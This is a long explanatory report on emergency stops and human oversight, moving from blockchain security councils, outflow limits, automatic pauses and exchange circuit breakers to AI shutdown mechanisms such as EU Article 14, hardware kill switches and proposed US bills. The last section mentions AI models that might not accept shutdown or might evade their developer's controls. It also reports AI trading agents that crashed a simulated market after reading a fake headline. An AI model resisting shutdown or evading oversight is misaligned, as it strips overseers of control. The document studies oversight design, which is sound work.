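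Narrow emergency stops don't seem to take longer than broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, stops aimed at one account or feature took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those covering a whole protocol or network. But the groups are small, and a network may have no narrow tool ready when an attack starts. In that case, halting the whole network can give people time to build one, as it did at Flow.

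A halt is hardest to judge when no theft has happened yet. Cosmos Hub halted as a precaution on 30 November 2026, less than three months after its 25-hour halt over the Neutron theft. Suppose a halt would cost users $1 million in lost business and would certainly prevent an attack that would cost them $50 million. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 2 percent, but nobody can measure that chance well in an emergency. Afterwards, a needless halt may look the same as one that scared off a thief, so users have little evidence for deciding whether to trust the people who called it next time.

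Users may also not know that such a power exists. The exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 could already freeze funds, while another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes. One of the chains, VeChain, disputed Bybit's description of its power as hidden. It said that its validators enforce a list of blocked addresses that token holders authorised by vote in 2019. The effect on a blocked account is the same whether or not the power is hidden, but people who knew about the vote could have decided whether to keep their money on VeChain.

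### Can users leave in time?

Users who distrust a council or a governance vote can protect themselves by leaving, if they have enough warning. The time they have to notice a change and decide what to do about it is

time to decide = delay before the change − time needed to withdraw

On a layer-2 network where withdrawals take seven days, a two-day delay leaves users 2 − 7 = −5 days to decide whether to leave. To get out before a change takes effect, a user would have to start withdrawing five days before anyone queued it.

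| Type of change | Delay | Withdrawal | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day timelock | 2 days | 7 days | None (5 days too short) |
| Seven-day timelock | 7 days | 7 days | None |
| Arbitrum, after an ordinary vote | At least 18 days | About 7 days | About 11 days |
| Arbitrum, by the security council | None | About 7 days | None (7 days too short) |

Arbitrum's 18 days consist of eight days of waiting on Arbitrum, about a week for the approved change to reach Ethereum, and three more days there. A user who first hears of the change on day nine can still withdraw by day 16, but one who waits until day 12 can't withdraw in time. Anyone who followed the proposal from the start would have about another month.

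Users can often leave sooner by selling their claim to a company willing to wait the seven days. This works well on an ordinary day, but if thousands of people are trying to escape a harmful change, there will be too few buyers or they will demand a large discount, because they would be taking on the same risk. A halt can also use up the exit window, since nobody can withdraw from a stopped chain while the clock on Ethereum keeps running. Protocols could prevent this by extending the delay by the length of the halt.

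The last row of the table matters most because the 11-day window exists only for changes made through a vote, and the council can make almost any change without a vote. So an Arbitrum user who counts on being able to leave depends on at least four of the twelve council members refusing to sign anything harmful.

For its middle rating, L2BEAT requires a council to have at least eight members and to need signatures from at least 75 percent of them to act. Members from outside the organisation running the network must be numerous enough to block a decision on their own. Users must also have at least seven days to leave before an unwanted change made by anyone other than the council takes effect. Arbitrum's threshold of nine out of twelve signatures is exactly 75 percent.

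For L2BEAT's top rating, users must have at least 30 days to leave, and a council may act immediately only on software errors that can be proved on the blockchain itself. The thefts from KelpDAO and Binance involved no error in Arbitrum's software, so a council that met this standard could not have frozen the money in either case. L2BEAT treats broad emergency power as something a network may need when it is young but should give up as it matures.

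### Ways to limit the power

The narrowest approach limits a council to a list of permitted actions. The Ethereum Name Service, which gives accounts readable names, has a council that can only cancel proposals and needs four of eight signatures to do so. ENS DAO, the organisation that governs the service, publishes when the council should cancel a proposal, such as when it breaks the organisation's constitution or was approved with malicious intent. Attackers who took control of this council could obstruct the organisation but could not take its money.

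*Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, an earlier review of the council, advised against restricting the council to a veto. In May 2026 engineers found a fault in Arbitrum's own timelock that supports this advice. A function could remove the bridge's permission to put approved changes into the queue. A second *Security Council Emergency Action* notice (2026) says the council installed a repair about 66 hours after the foundation alerted it. A veto could not have repaired the fault, and a public vote on the repair would have revealed it weeks before fixing it. In October 2025 the council fixed another fault in just over two hours, according to an earlier *Security Council Emergency Action* notice (2025).

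A council that can replace code needs different limits. *The Bounded Authority Problem*, by jemhs, uses the April freeze to examine several, including a standard of evidence and a fixed end date for the power. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing criteria before an incident. Friederike Ernst, co-founder of Gnosis, has suggested criteria a team could weigh, such as the type of attack, how new it is and how much of the chain's money is affected. Elem and Talmon would add a threshold for each.

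Published criteria would give voters and courts a standard for judging a council's actions, and give reluctant members a respectable reason to refuse, but they would not physically stop the council. If the criteria were too tight, thieves could learn from them how to stay just below the threshold, and the council could be unable to respond to a kind of attack that nobody had foreseen.

Elections are another check. Arbitrum's token holders elect half of the council every six months, and DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026) lists six members chosen a month after the first freeze. Voters who opposed such freezes could elect members who promised to refuse, and four such members could block the next one. But elections are an imprecise way to judge a single decision, and they can't return an account's money.

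More directly, a network could let every emergency freeze lapse after 60 days unless token holders voted to confirm it. On the April timetable, voting ended on 28 May and a transfer could have taken effect from 15 June, 55 days after the freeze, so 60 days would have been just long enough even with the delay in court. But low turnout or a longer court order could return the money to the thief. The network could pause the 60-day limit while a court considered the matter, though anyone could then prolong a freeze by filing a claim.

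Emergency powers can also expire, as Balancer's had for its older pools. Elem and Talmon suggest tying the end date to evidence that the code is safe, such as a long period in which paid researchers find no serious flaws. They also suggest requiring councils to seek a new mandate periodically. Renewal can become routine, as it has in Israel, but each vote still gives opponents a scheduled chance to make their case.

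After the Balancer theft, StakeWise's seven-member multisig destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's account and created replacements under the organisation's control, recovering $20.7 million in all. StakeWise's own team held only one of the seven signatures. The team then called a vote on giving up the multisig's power to destroy and replace tokens. This would free users from worrying that the multisig might destroy their tokens, but it would also rule out a similar rescue after another theft.

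### Is it better for nobody to have the power?

Critics argue that these interventions defeat the purpose of automatic rules, because people put money in a smart contract so that they don't have to trust whoever runs it. After the April freeze, an entrepreneur called Duo Nine warned that "with good justification any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet". Banks can also freeze accounts, but their customers have a regulator to complain to and established law on when a bank may do it, whereas Arbitrum's users were left asking in forum posts what the rules were.

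The critics' strongest argument is that other people will make demands on the council. Once everyone knows that nine people can move any asset, the council can expect requests from creditors, police forces and governments, who would gain nothing by asking if nobody could intervene on the network. The families' claim over the KelpDAO ether was one of the first such requests, and it arrived within two weeks.

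Supporters reply that thieves would otherwise keep the money. The April freeze recovered about a quarter of what KelpDAO lost without halting the network. Samczsun, who founded the security group SEAL, hoped the industry would stop being an "infinite money glitch for hackers". Victims sometimes recover money without such a power. Euler, a lending protocol with no emergency override, lost $197 million in 2023 and got its funds back by negotiating with the thief. Negotiation is less likely to work with a group working for North Korea, which has much less to fear from the police.

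The council would still have had this power if it had refused to use it. It could already replace the Inbox's code before April, because it needs that ability to repair the network. Arbitrum users were therefore already exposed to nine signers, and the freeze made this obvious. Critics who want to remove the risk have to argue for taking away the council's ability to make immediate repairs, and accept that the next serious flaw in Arbitrum's software might stay open through a vote and the 18 days after it.

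How reasonable that is depends on the code. While serious flaws are still turning up, as they did in October 2025 and May 2026, losing the power to fix them quickly would probably put more money at risk than an elected council does. This supports a power to repair Arbitrum's own software. It is a much weaker argument for a power over individual accounts, which could have its own published rules and a deadline for approval by vote. Both powers now depend on the same nine signatures.

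## If machines pull the brake, are humans still in charge?

Software can stop an attack that would be over before anyone read an alert. But people have to decide in advance what should trigger the stop, so they exercise much of their control before an emergency begins. They keep more control during the emergency if the automatic stop gives them time to decide what to do next than if it determines the outcome without them.

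At Binance, an attacker took $2.53 billion in a single transaction less than four minutes after gaining control of a wallet. Three weeks later, Taylor Monahan, the researcher who had alerted Tether that evening, urged teams to install automatic stops and monitoring rather than rely only on audits, according to Basis Desk's *Taylor Monahan Urges Crypto Circuit Breakers Over Audits* (2026). There are four main kinds of automatic stop.

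| Automatic stop | What triggers it | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow limit | Too much money leaving within a set period | The limit, and what happens above it |
| Size-triggered delay | A very large transfer | The size, and whether to cancel the transfer while it waits |
| Automatic pause | Software detecting a likely attack | How sure the software must be, and when to restart |
| Pre-execution rule | A transaction whose result would break the rule | The rule |

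### Slowing the money down

An outflow limit caps how much money can leave a protocol in a given period. ERC-7265, a proposed Ethereum standard, lets a protocol set a separate limit for each asset. When a withdrawal would exceed the limit, the protocol can either reject it or hold the money for a cooling-off period, according to Trust Wallet's guide to the standard. Meir Bank, who supports the standard, told The Block that teams usually notice a hack too late to stop it (*Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*).

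The most a thief can take is roughly

limit per hour × hours until people stop the attack

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and lets at most $5 million leave in any hour. If keyholders pause it within an hour of the first theft, it loses at most $5 million. If everyone is asleep for eight hours, it loses up to $40 million, and after 20 hours it could lose everything. The limit gives people time to respond, but they still have to notice the attack. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* applies the same idea to a wallet for AI agents, where a person must approve each transaction above a 24-hour limit.

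After the Binance theft, Austin Campbell, founder of Zero Knowledge Group, proposed an automatic 24-hour wait whenever anyone moves $1 billion (Basis Desk, *Austin Campbell Calls for 24-Hour Clock on Crypto Moves*, 2026). The rule would have delayed the $2.53 billion transaction if it counted all 64 assets together. It would not have delayed the 780 million USDC that the attacker moved later, and an attacker who knew about the rule could have avoided the delay by splitting the largest transfer into three.

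Counting a running total prevents this, but many honest customers withdrawing at once can then trigger the limit. Whether they do depends as much on the period the limit covers as on the amount. When Binance reopened withdrawals on 1 November, customers took out a net $3.64 billion in nine and a half hours, or about $380 million an hour. A limit of $1 billion a day would have stopped them in less than three hours. A limit of $1 billion an hour would probably have let most of them leave, and would still have interrupted the theft, most of which took about 20 minutes.

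The limit also has to be where an attacker can't bypass it. The Binance attacker bypassed the company's withdrawal software, so a limit in that software would have done nothing. Basis Desk reports that the improvements Binance announced after the theft included neither a timelock nor a hard cap on large transfers.

### Pausing without waiting for a person

On 7 May 2026, after 57 days of preparation, an attacker published a contract designed to steal about $1.52 million from Parallel, a stablecoin protocol. Monitoring software flagged the contract as malicious and paused Parallel within seconds, so the attack that followed failed. This account comes from Hypernative's *How DeFi Teams Automate Incident Response to Stop Exploits Before Funds Move* (2026).

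Parallel had set two thresholds, so that a mild irregularity would alert a person and a severe one would pause the protocol without human approval. The team gave the power to pause directly to an address that Hypernative controls, because collecting signatures for a multisig could have taken hours. The head of the company that runs services for Parallel preferred "a false pause we can investigate" to missing an attack by a minute.

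Hypernative sells this software, and its examples are all successes. The company gives no figure for false pauses, which a protocol would need before deciding whether to buy. One of its examples suggests that people can sometimes respond well enough. In September 2024, its software detected unusual activity at Olympus DAO within three minutes, and the team, acting by hand, kept the loss to $29,000 out of $180 million. Olympus then automated its pause so that the next response wouldn't depend on someone being awake.

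The rescue at Parallel was possible because the attacker published the hostile contract before using it. Many attackers leave such a gap, but they can avoid it by doing both in the same transaction. Parallel has also given Hypernative's address the power to pause the protocol. Anyone who gained control of that address could do the same, and perhaps pause other customers' protocols at the same moment, but they couldn't take the money if the address can only pause.

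### Rules checked before a transaction runs

The Credible Layer, built by the company Phylax Systems, rejects harmful transactions before they take effect. Linea, a layer-2 network, adopted it in January 2026. Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* explains the process:

1. A protocol's developers write a rule about what a transaction must never do, and register it with the network.
2. A user sends a transaction to the sequencer, the computer that puts the network's transactions in order.
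3. Software beside the sequencer runs the transaction on a copy of the network and compares the results with the rules.
4. If the transaction breaks a rule, the sequencer drops it. Otherwise it goes into a block as usual.

This can protect old contracts that nobody can change, because the protocol's own code stays the same. Linea advertises that the rules work without human intervention or a manual pause during an attack. Elem and Talmon go further and write that the design "provides zero false positives by construction".

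That is true only if a false positive means blocking a transaction that obeys the rules. Users care whether the system blocks legitimate transactions, and a perfectly enforced rule can do that every time. For example, Linea's own guide describes a sample rule as preventing "unauthorized" changes of a contract's owner, but the code compares the owner before and after the transaction and rejects any difference. The code doesn't check who requested the change, so it would also block one made by the rightful owner.

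A rule like this would have stopped the takeover at Drift, but it would also have blocked any honest replacement of Drift's administrator. Developers could write a better rule that allows a change of owner after two days in a timelock. The software can check that the two days have passed, but not whether the person behind the change is honest, so somebody would still have to review the queued changes.

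More sophisticated rules have the same problem. The lending protocol Euler has a rule that no single transaction may make a healthy account eligible for liquidation. A violation is a good sign of an attack, but a legitimate price update after a crash can have the same effect on many accounts at once. Developers therefore have to exempt price updates from the rule, and attackers can study any exemption because the rules are public.

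Phylax Systems provides a tool that runs a new rule against past transactions to see if it would have blocked any. This should catch rules that interfere with everyday use, but it is much less useful for rare events. The example in the documentation covers 100 blocks, about 20 minutes on Ethereum, and the ownership rule would pass if nobody had replaced the owner in that time. An emergency rescue, such as the forced liquidation at Venus, may never have happened before, in which case even a long history wouldn't include it.

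Rules also stop only the attacks their writers thought of. Each early user that Elem and Talmon list had written between one and six rules. Linea's guide links to past thefts that suitable rules would have prevented, but a rule is much easier to write after seeing how the theft worked.

### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Software that looks for suspicious behaviour, as Hypernative's does, can make mistakes in both directions. Even a very accurate detector will mostly produce false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one transaction in a million is an attack, and the detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest transactions. In a million transactions there will be, on average,

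- real attacks caught: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000), or about 0.1 percent. Catching every attack instead of 99 percent would hardly change that chance. To make half the alarms real, the detector would have to flag only about one honest transaction in a million.

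Asking a person to check each alarm doesn't solve the problem. Checking 1,000 alarms at five minutes each takes 83 hours, and someone who has dismissed hundreds in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too.

The same detector would work far better on governance proposals. Cai and colleagues found 69 malicious proposals among 10,190. With the same error rates, the detector would catch 68 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so nearly seven in eight alarms would be real. Checking only newly published contracts, or only withdrawals above a certain size, would also make a larger share of alarms real if attacks are more common among them.

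The harm a false alarm does depends on what it stops. If a real attack would cost $50 million, preventing one is worth 1,000 false alarms only if each costs less than about $50,000. Rejecting or holding a single withdrawal usually costs much less than that, but pausing a whole lending protocol may cost more. So a detector that raises many false alarms can be useful for stopping individual transactions but unsuitable for triggering a pause.

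### Five seconds in 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. Their best-known success was a five-second halt during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when prices in American markets collapsed within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, a widely traded contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, contributed to the drop. Each sale pushed the price low enough to trigger the next.

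CME, the exchange that runs this market, had software that looked for this pattern. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes how the software stopped all trades for five seconds while letting traders enter, change and cancel most kinds of order. Trading reopened slightly above the low, and the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

Duffy was the exchange's chairman, but the regulators who investigated the crash also concluded that the halt had worked. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their report, which found that orders to buy the contract had dropped from $6 billion that morning to $58 million by the time of the halt. The halt gave buyers time to return. The recovery was incomplete. FIA, the futures industry's association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but the number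 of waiting orders stayed much lower.

Nobody could have investigated the crash during the five-second halt. People had made the important decisions earlier, when they chose which pattern would trigger the halt and how long it would last. A committee advising the regulators thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but this moved the selling to other exchanges that had no similar rule, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Similarly, KelpDAO's pause could not stop its attacker from borrowing at Aave.

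Some trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. Each was a sensible precaution, but so many firms stopped buying at once that the crash got worse. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading when they didn't know if the prices were errors or signs of a catastrophe they hadn't heard about.

### Nearly 1,300 halts in 2015

After 2010, American regulators introduced trading halts for individual securities. If a security's price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. The range follows the average price over the previous five minutes. On 24 August 2015 these rules halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange), an average of more than three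 each.

The halts worked as written, but the restarts went badly. One exchange limited how far prices could move when trading reopened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that this slowed the recovery and left many orders unfilled. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran a brokerage firm, told the committee that professional traders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which helped keep the cycle of halts going. Prices had mostly recovered by midday.

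Meanwhile, a market-wide halt failed to trigger because it relied on old prices. The halt required the S&P 500 to fall 7 percent, but many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index used Friday's closing prices for them. The index showed a fall of 5.2 percent, while a fund that tracks it had fallen 7.8 percent, according to regulators' findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The quick recovery suggests that a wider halt may not have been needed. But the people who chose the 7 percent threshold meant a fall of that size to stop trading, and they learned about the flaw only afterwards.

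### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. On 4 January prices fell 5 percent, trading stopped, and investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell when it resumed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that prices then took seven minutes to reach the 7 percent limit. On 7 January they took one minute, according to DW.

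The regulator said the halt was not the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The limits were also very tight for such a volatile market. They would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

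*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the magnet effect, in which an approaching trading halt can add to the price fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors can't sell in response to news during a halt, so holding shares becomes riskier as a halt approaches. Some investors sell early to avoid being trapped, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The drop brings the halt closer and makes other investors want to sell.

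Their mathematical model produces the effect when they compare the same market with and without a halt. They then examined S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as prices approached the limit, they became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison inside it, because bad news can both bring prices close to a limit and make them volatile, and nobody can rerun those days without the halt.

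In the researchers' model, a halt can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation, but does harm if people mainly trade to reduce their risks. Chen recommends setting limits according to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. The American halt triggered four times in ten days in March 2020, though he saw no obvious signs of a breakdown.

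An outflow limit could create a stronger version of the same incentive. If a protocol lets at most $5 million leave each hour, depositors who suspect trouble have a reason to withdraw before other depositors or the thief can use up the allowance.

### Halts for AI traders

An experiment suggests that halts designed for earlier markets may miss crashes caused by AI agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three AI models a fake headline about a company being under investigation, and the models usually sold all their shares. The researchers then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that traded as the models had. With 400 agents, the headline lowered the price by about 9.6 percent.

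The rule that had halted trading so often in 2015 didn't trigger in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and the permitted range moved down with it. A faster rule, which froze orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, reduced the drop to 1.1 percent.

The faster rule also halted trading when nothing was wrong. With agents based on one of the models, it triggered an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, which could freeze orders for up to 24 minutes of that hour. It triggered 0.6 times per hour with another model and never with the third, whose agents didn't trade in calm markets. A looser threshold reduced the 2.4 false halts to 1.5 and still prevented the crashes. The simulation favours halts in one respect, because it always includes traders who know the shares' true value and buy when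 the price is too low, whereas such buyers often stayed away on 24 August 2015.

The choice of automatic response also matters. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell everything after a 3 percent loss, instead of stopping them from trading, sales triggered more sales and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Some crypto investors use similar automatic exits. Hypernative says the fund Clearstar had withdrawn its money from a hacked protocol before its staff knew about the attack. This protected Clearstar, but if every large depositor did the same, a false alarm could lead them to drain a protocol.

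### Triggering the stop on purpose

If anyone can trigger an automatic stop, an attacker can use it to halt the system. This is the security reviewer Gonçalo's main objection to outflow limits in *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*. Under ERC-7265, recent deposits temporarily raise the amount that can leave. An attacker can deposit a large sum, wait for the increase to expire, and then withdraw it all. The withdrawal uses up the ordinary limit and can pause the whole protocol. The attacker loses little except fees and the use of the money while waiting.

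A longer-lasting extra allowance makes this harder, but it also leaves new deposits unprotected for longer. No setting avoids both problems, and Gonçalo points out that the right setting changes as a protocol grows.

Several kinds of people could profit from a false stop. A borrower facing liquidation could use one to gain time. Compound's auditors feared that a pause guardian might take this advantage, and false stops would give it to any wealthy borrower. Someone could also bet against the protocol's token and then cause a pause that frightens its holders. A thief could trigger repeated false pauses until the team raised the threshold or switched the software off, and then attack.

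The best protection against false stops is to stop as little as possible. An attacker gains less from triggering one if the protocol holds only the withdrawal that exceeds the limit and still lets borrowers repay loans and add collateral. Protocols can also require two independent warning signs before a full pause. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that needed a second source for a headline ignored the fake one. But when this check failed half the time, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs with 400 agents, so the check works better alongside a halt than as a replacement for one.

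### Who decides when to restart?

Many designers favour letting software stop the system and having people decide when to restart it. They can also make the stop lapse unless somebody confirms it, so that a false alarm does not become a long outage. This arrangement suits only some dangers.

Exchanges restart trading on a timer because a panic may pass without anyone repairing anything. Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* describes a similar outflow limit, whose allowance refills over time so that withdrawals resume without anyone having to decide. But faulty code will still be faulty when the timer ends, so a thief who has found the fault only has to wait, and may be better prepared the second time.

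Whether a pause should lapse or continue by default when nobody has responded therefore depends on how often the alarm is real. With the same costs as in the earlier example of a precautionary halt, staying paused is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 percent. For the detector with 1,000 false alarms per attack, the chance is 0.1 percent, so the pause should lapse. If half the alarms are real, the pause should continue until somebody has checked.

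A pause that expires automatically also has to last long enough for people to respond. An hour may suit a team with staff on call, but it would have been far too short for most of the protocols in the older survey of attacks. A sensible compromise is to reopen gradually, allowing repayments first and then withdrawals under a low limit. This reduces the damage if the team is asleep or the alarm is false.

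Even with enough time, people may approve whatever the software has done. Staff who see only a risk score and a button marked "confirm" can overrule the software but have little basis for doing so. They need to see the transaction that triggered the stop and what it would have done, and to be able to restart the system without proving that the alarm was false. They are also more likely to overrule the software if they don't work for the company that sells it.

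A protocol's operators can check whether human review is working by recording how often reviewers lift a stop early and how often they are right. If reviewers confirm nearly all alarms even though most are false, they are only approving the software's decisions. Adding harmless test alarms would show whether reviewers can tell false alarms from real ones.

When a pre-execution rule blocks a transaction, the transaction has already failed, so a person has nothing left to confirm and the user can only ask for the rule to change. People can oversee these rules only when writing or revising them. On Linea, a new rule waits in a timelock before it takes effect. Users can object during that time to a rule that would trap them, but only if somebody reads the code.

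## How far do these lessons carry to AI agents?

Timelocks and emergency pauses carry over well to rare, easily recognised decisions about AI, such as releasing a new model or giving an AI agent access to a bank account. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by running code, sending messages and operating other software. Timelocks and pauses suit its everyday actions much less well, because it can take hundreds of them in an afternoon, and usually nobody outside the company running it can see any of them.

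Lawmakers and companies are working on rules for both the rare decisions and the everyday actions.

| Measure | What it would let people do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Override or stop an AI system in a high-risk use | Law, but most of it applies only from December 2027 |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Shut down Microsoft's own models | Draft, with a revision meant to guide development from 2027 |
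| Satya Nadella's "emergency brake" | Stop any model in the middle of a task | Argument in an essay |
| Vitalik Buterin's hardware signatures | Stop the world's large AI computers within a week | Proposal from January 2025 |
| US SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Keep a new model from helping to build its successors for 14 days | Voluntary policy |

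### A stop button for each system

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to override or reverse a system's output and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the duty would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that books flights. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

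Article 14 deals most directly with two of the five conditions for oversight, understanding and power. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers must also stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for overseers to respond. A company could install a working stop button on a system that finishes before anyone can press it, although a regulator might well not accept that as effective oversight.

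The article also gives only narrow protection against a single careless overseer. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. But both may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Two police officers who see the same misleading confidence score can easily make the same mistake, as Bybit's signers did when they all used the same altered website.

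Microsoft's draft code of conduct relies partly on the models' own compliance. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Developers try to train models to accept shutdown, but nobody can confirm that a model will do so by reading its code, as anyone can confirm that a smart contract will pause.

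In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that the controls should be outside the model. He compares a capable model to an employee who has access to important systems and might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He says an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. These controls would meet the conditions of power and notice better than a trained behaviour could. But the essay does not set a minimum time, and a stop is useful only while the task is still running.

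Attackers could also deceive the authorised person, as they did with Drift's signers, or steal that person's login. As with a protocol, either attack would do less harm if the login could stop a model but not widen its permissions.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task can leave the work half done, a problem that blockchains mostly avoid. A blockchain transaction either completes or has no effect, so a pause can't leave a loan partly made. An agent moving customer records between two databases might stop with some records in each and a few in neither. Article 14 addresses this by requiring a "safe state", but somebody has to work out what that is for each kind of task. Staff also need a way to finish or undo the interrupted work, or they may hesitate to stop the agent.

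### Stopping every machine at once

Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a much broader stop in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large-scale AI hardware, though not consumer devices, would contain a chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. At least one would have no military ties. The signatures would cover every device, so the bodies couldn't authorise one country's machines and switch off another's. He suggested using this to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, but preferred to try legal liability first.

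A protocol normally keeps running unless someone pauses it, whereas this hardware would stop unless three bodies all signed to keep it running. This makes the stop hard to sabotage, because an attacker would need all three signatures to keep the machines on. But any one of the bodies could shut everything down by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so to win a concession.

Accidents would matter too. Suppose each body has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week because of a strike, a technical fault or a budget dispute. The chance of getting all 156 signatures in a year is

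0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21

so there is a 79 percent chance of at least one unintended shutdown. If each body failed only one week in a thousand, the chance would still be about 14 percent. Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce it to about 1.5 percent with the original failure rate, but then no single body could stop the machines.

The weekly schedule also limits which dangers the system could address. If a body learns of a threat just after signing, the machines run for nearly seven more days. That may be soon enough to interrupt a training run lasting months, but it wouldn't help against an AI system that was already attacking a power grid.

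### Government power to halt a model

The SAFE AI Act would give American officials a more selective power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs and Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline on 19 November 2026 and draft text on 2 December.

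Other parts of the draft are meant to work before an emergency. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would let the center ban fully automated AI research.

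The evaluators could provide the notice and understanding that many token holders lacked, and a limit on growth could provide the time. But Hashim and colleagues report that most measures would take 18 months to start, while the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, then for those 18 months the Commerce Secretary could order a halt without help from the people best placed to judge when one is needed.

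The Secretary is also a single political appointee, so a company with influence in the government might escape a halt or get one imposed on a competitor. The sponsors promise due process, which would help a company contest an unjustified order, but a legal challenge could also delay a justified one. The MONITOR Act, a rival proposal, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A slow or undecided regulator would delay the release under that rule but let it go ahead under the emergency power.

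Anthropic has proposed a higher threshold for intervention. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

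The draft gives independent evaluators up to 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. That could be reasonable for a danger found in testing, before anyone else can use the model. It would be far too long for an attack in progress, given that most of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance left in about 20 minutes.

Under this draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule prevents companies from directly paying for favorable results, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid alarming the client. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator assigned them to companies.

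Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown without specifying what evidence should trigger it or who should act, and without anyone having tested the procedure. Binance had the authority to cancel its attacker's access, but its staff had to invent the procedure during the theft. Rehearsals would show whether an AI company could carry out a shutdown order before its models did serious damage.

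### A delay window for new models

Anthropic's waiting period is the closest of these measures to a timelock. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

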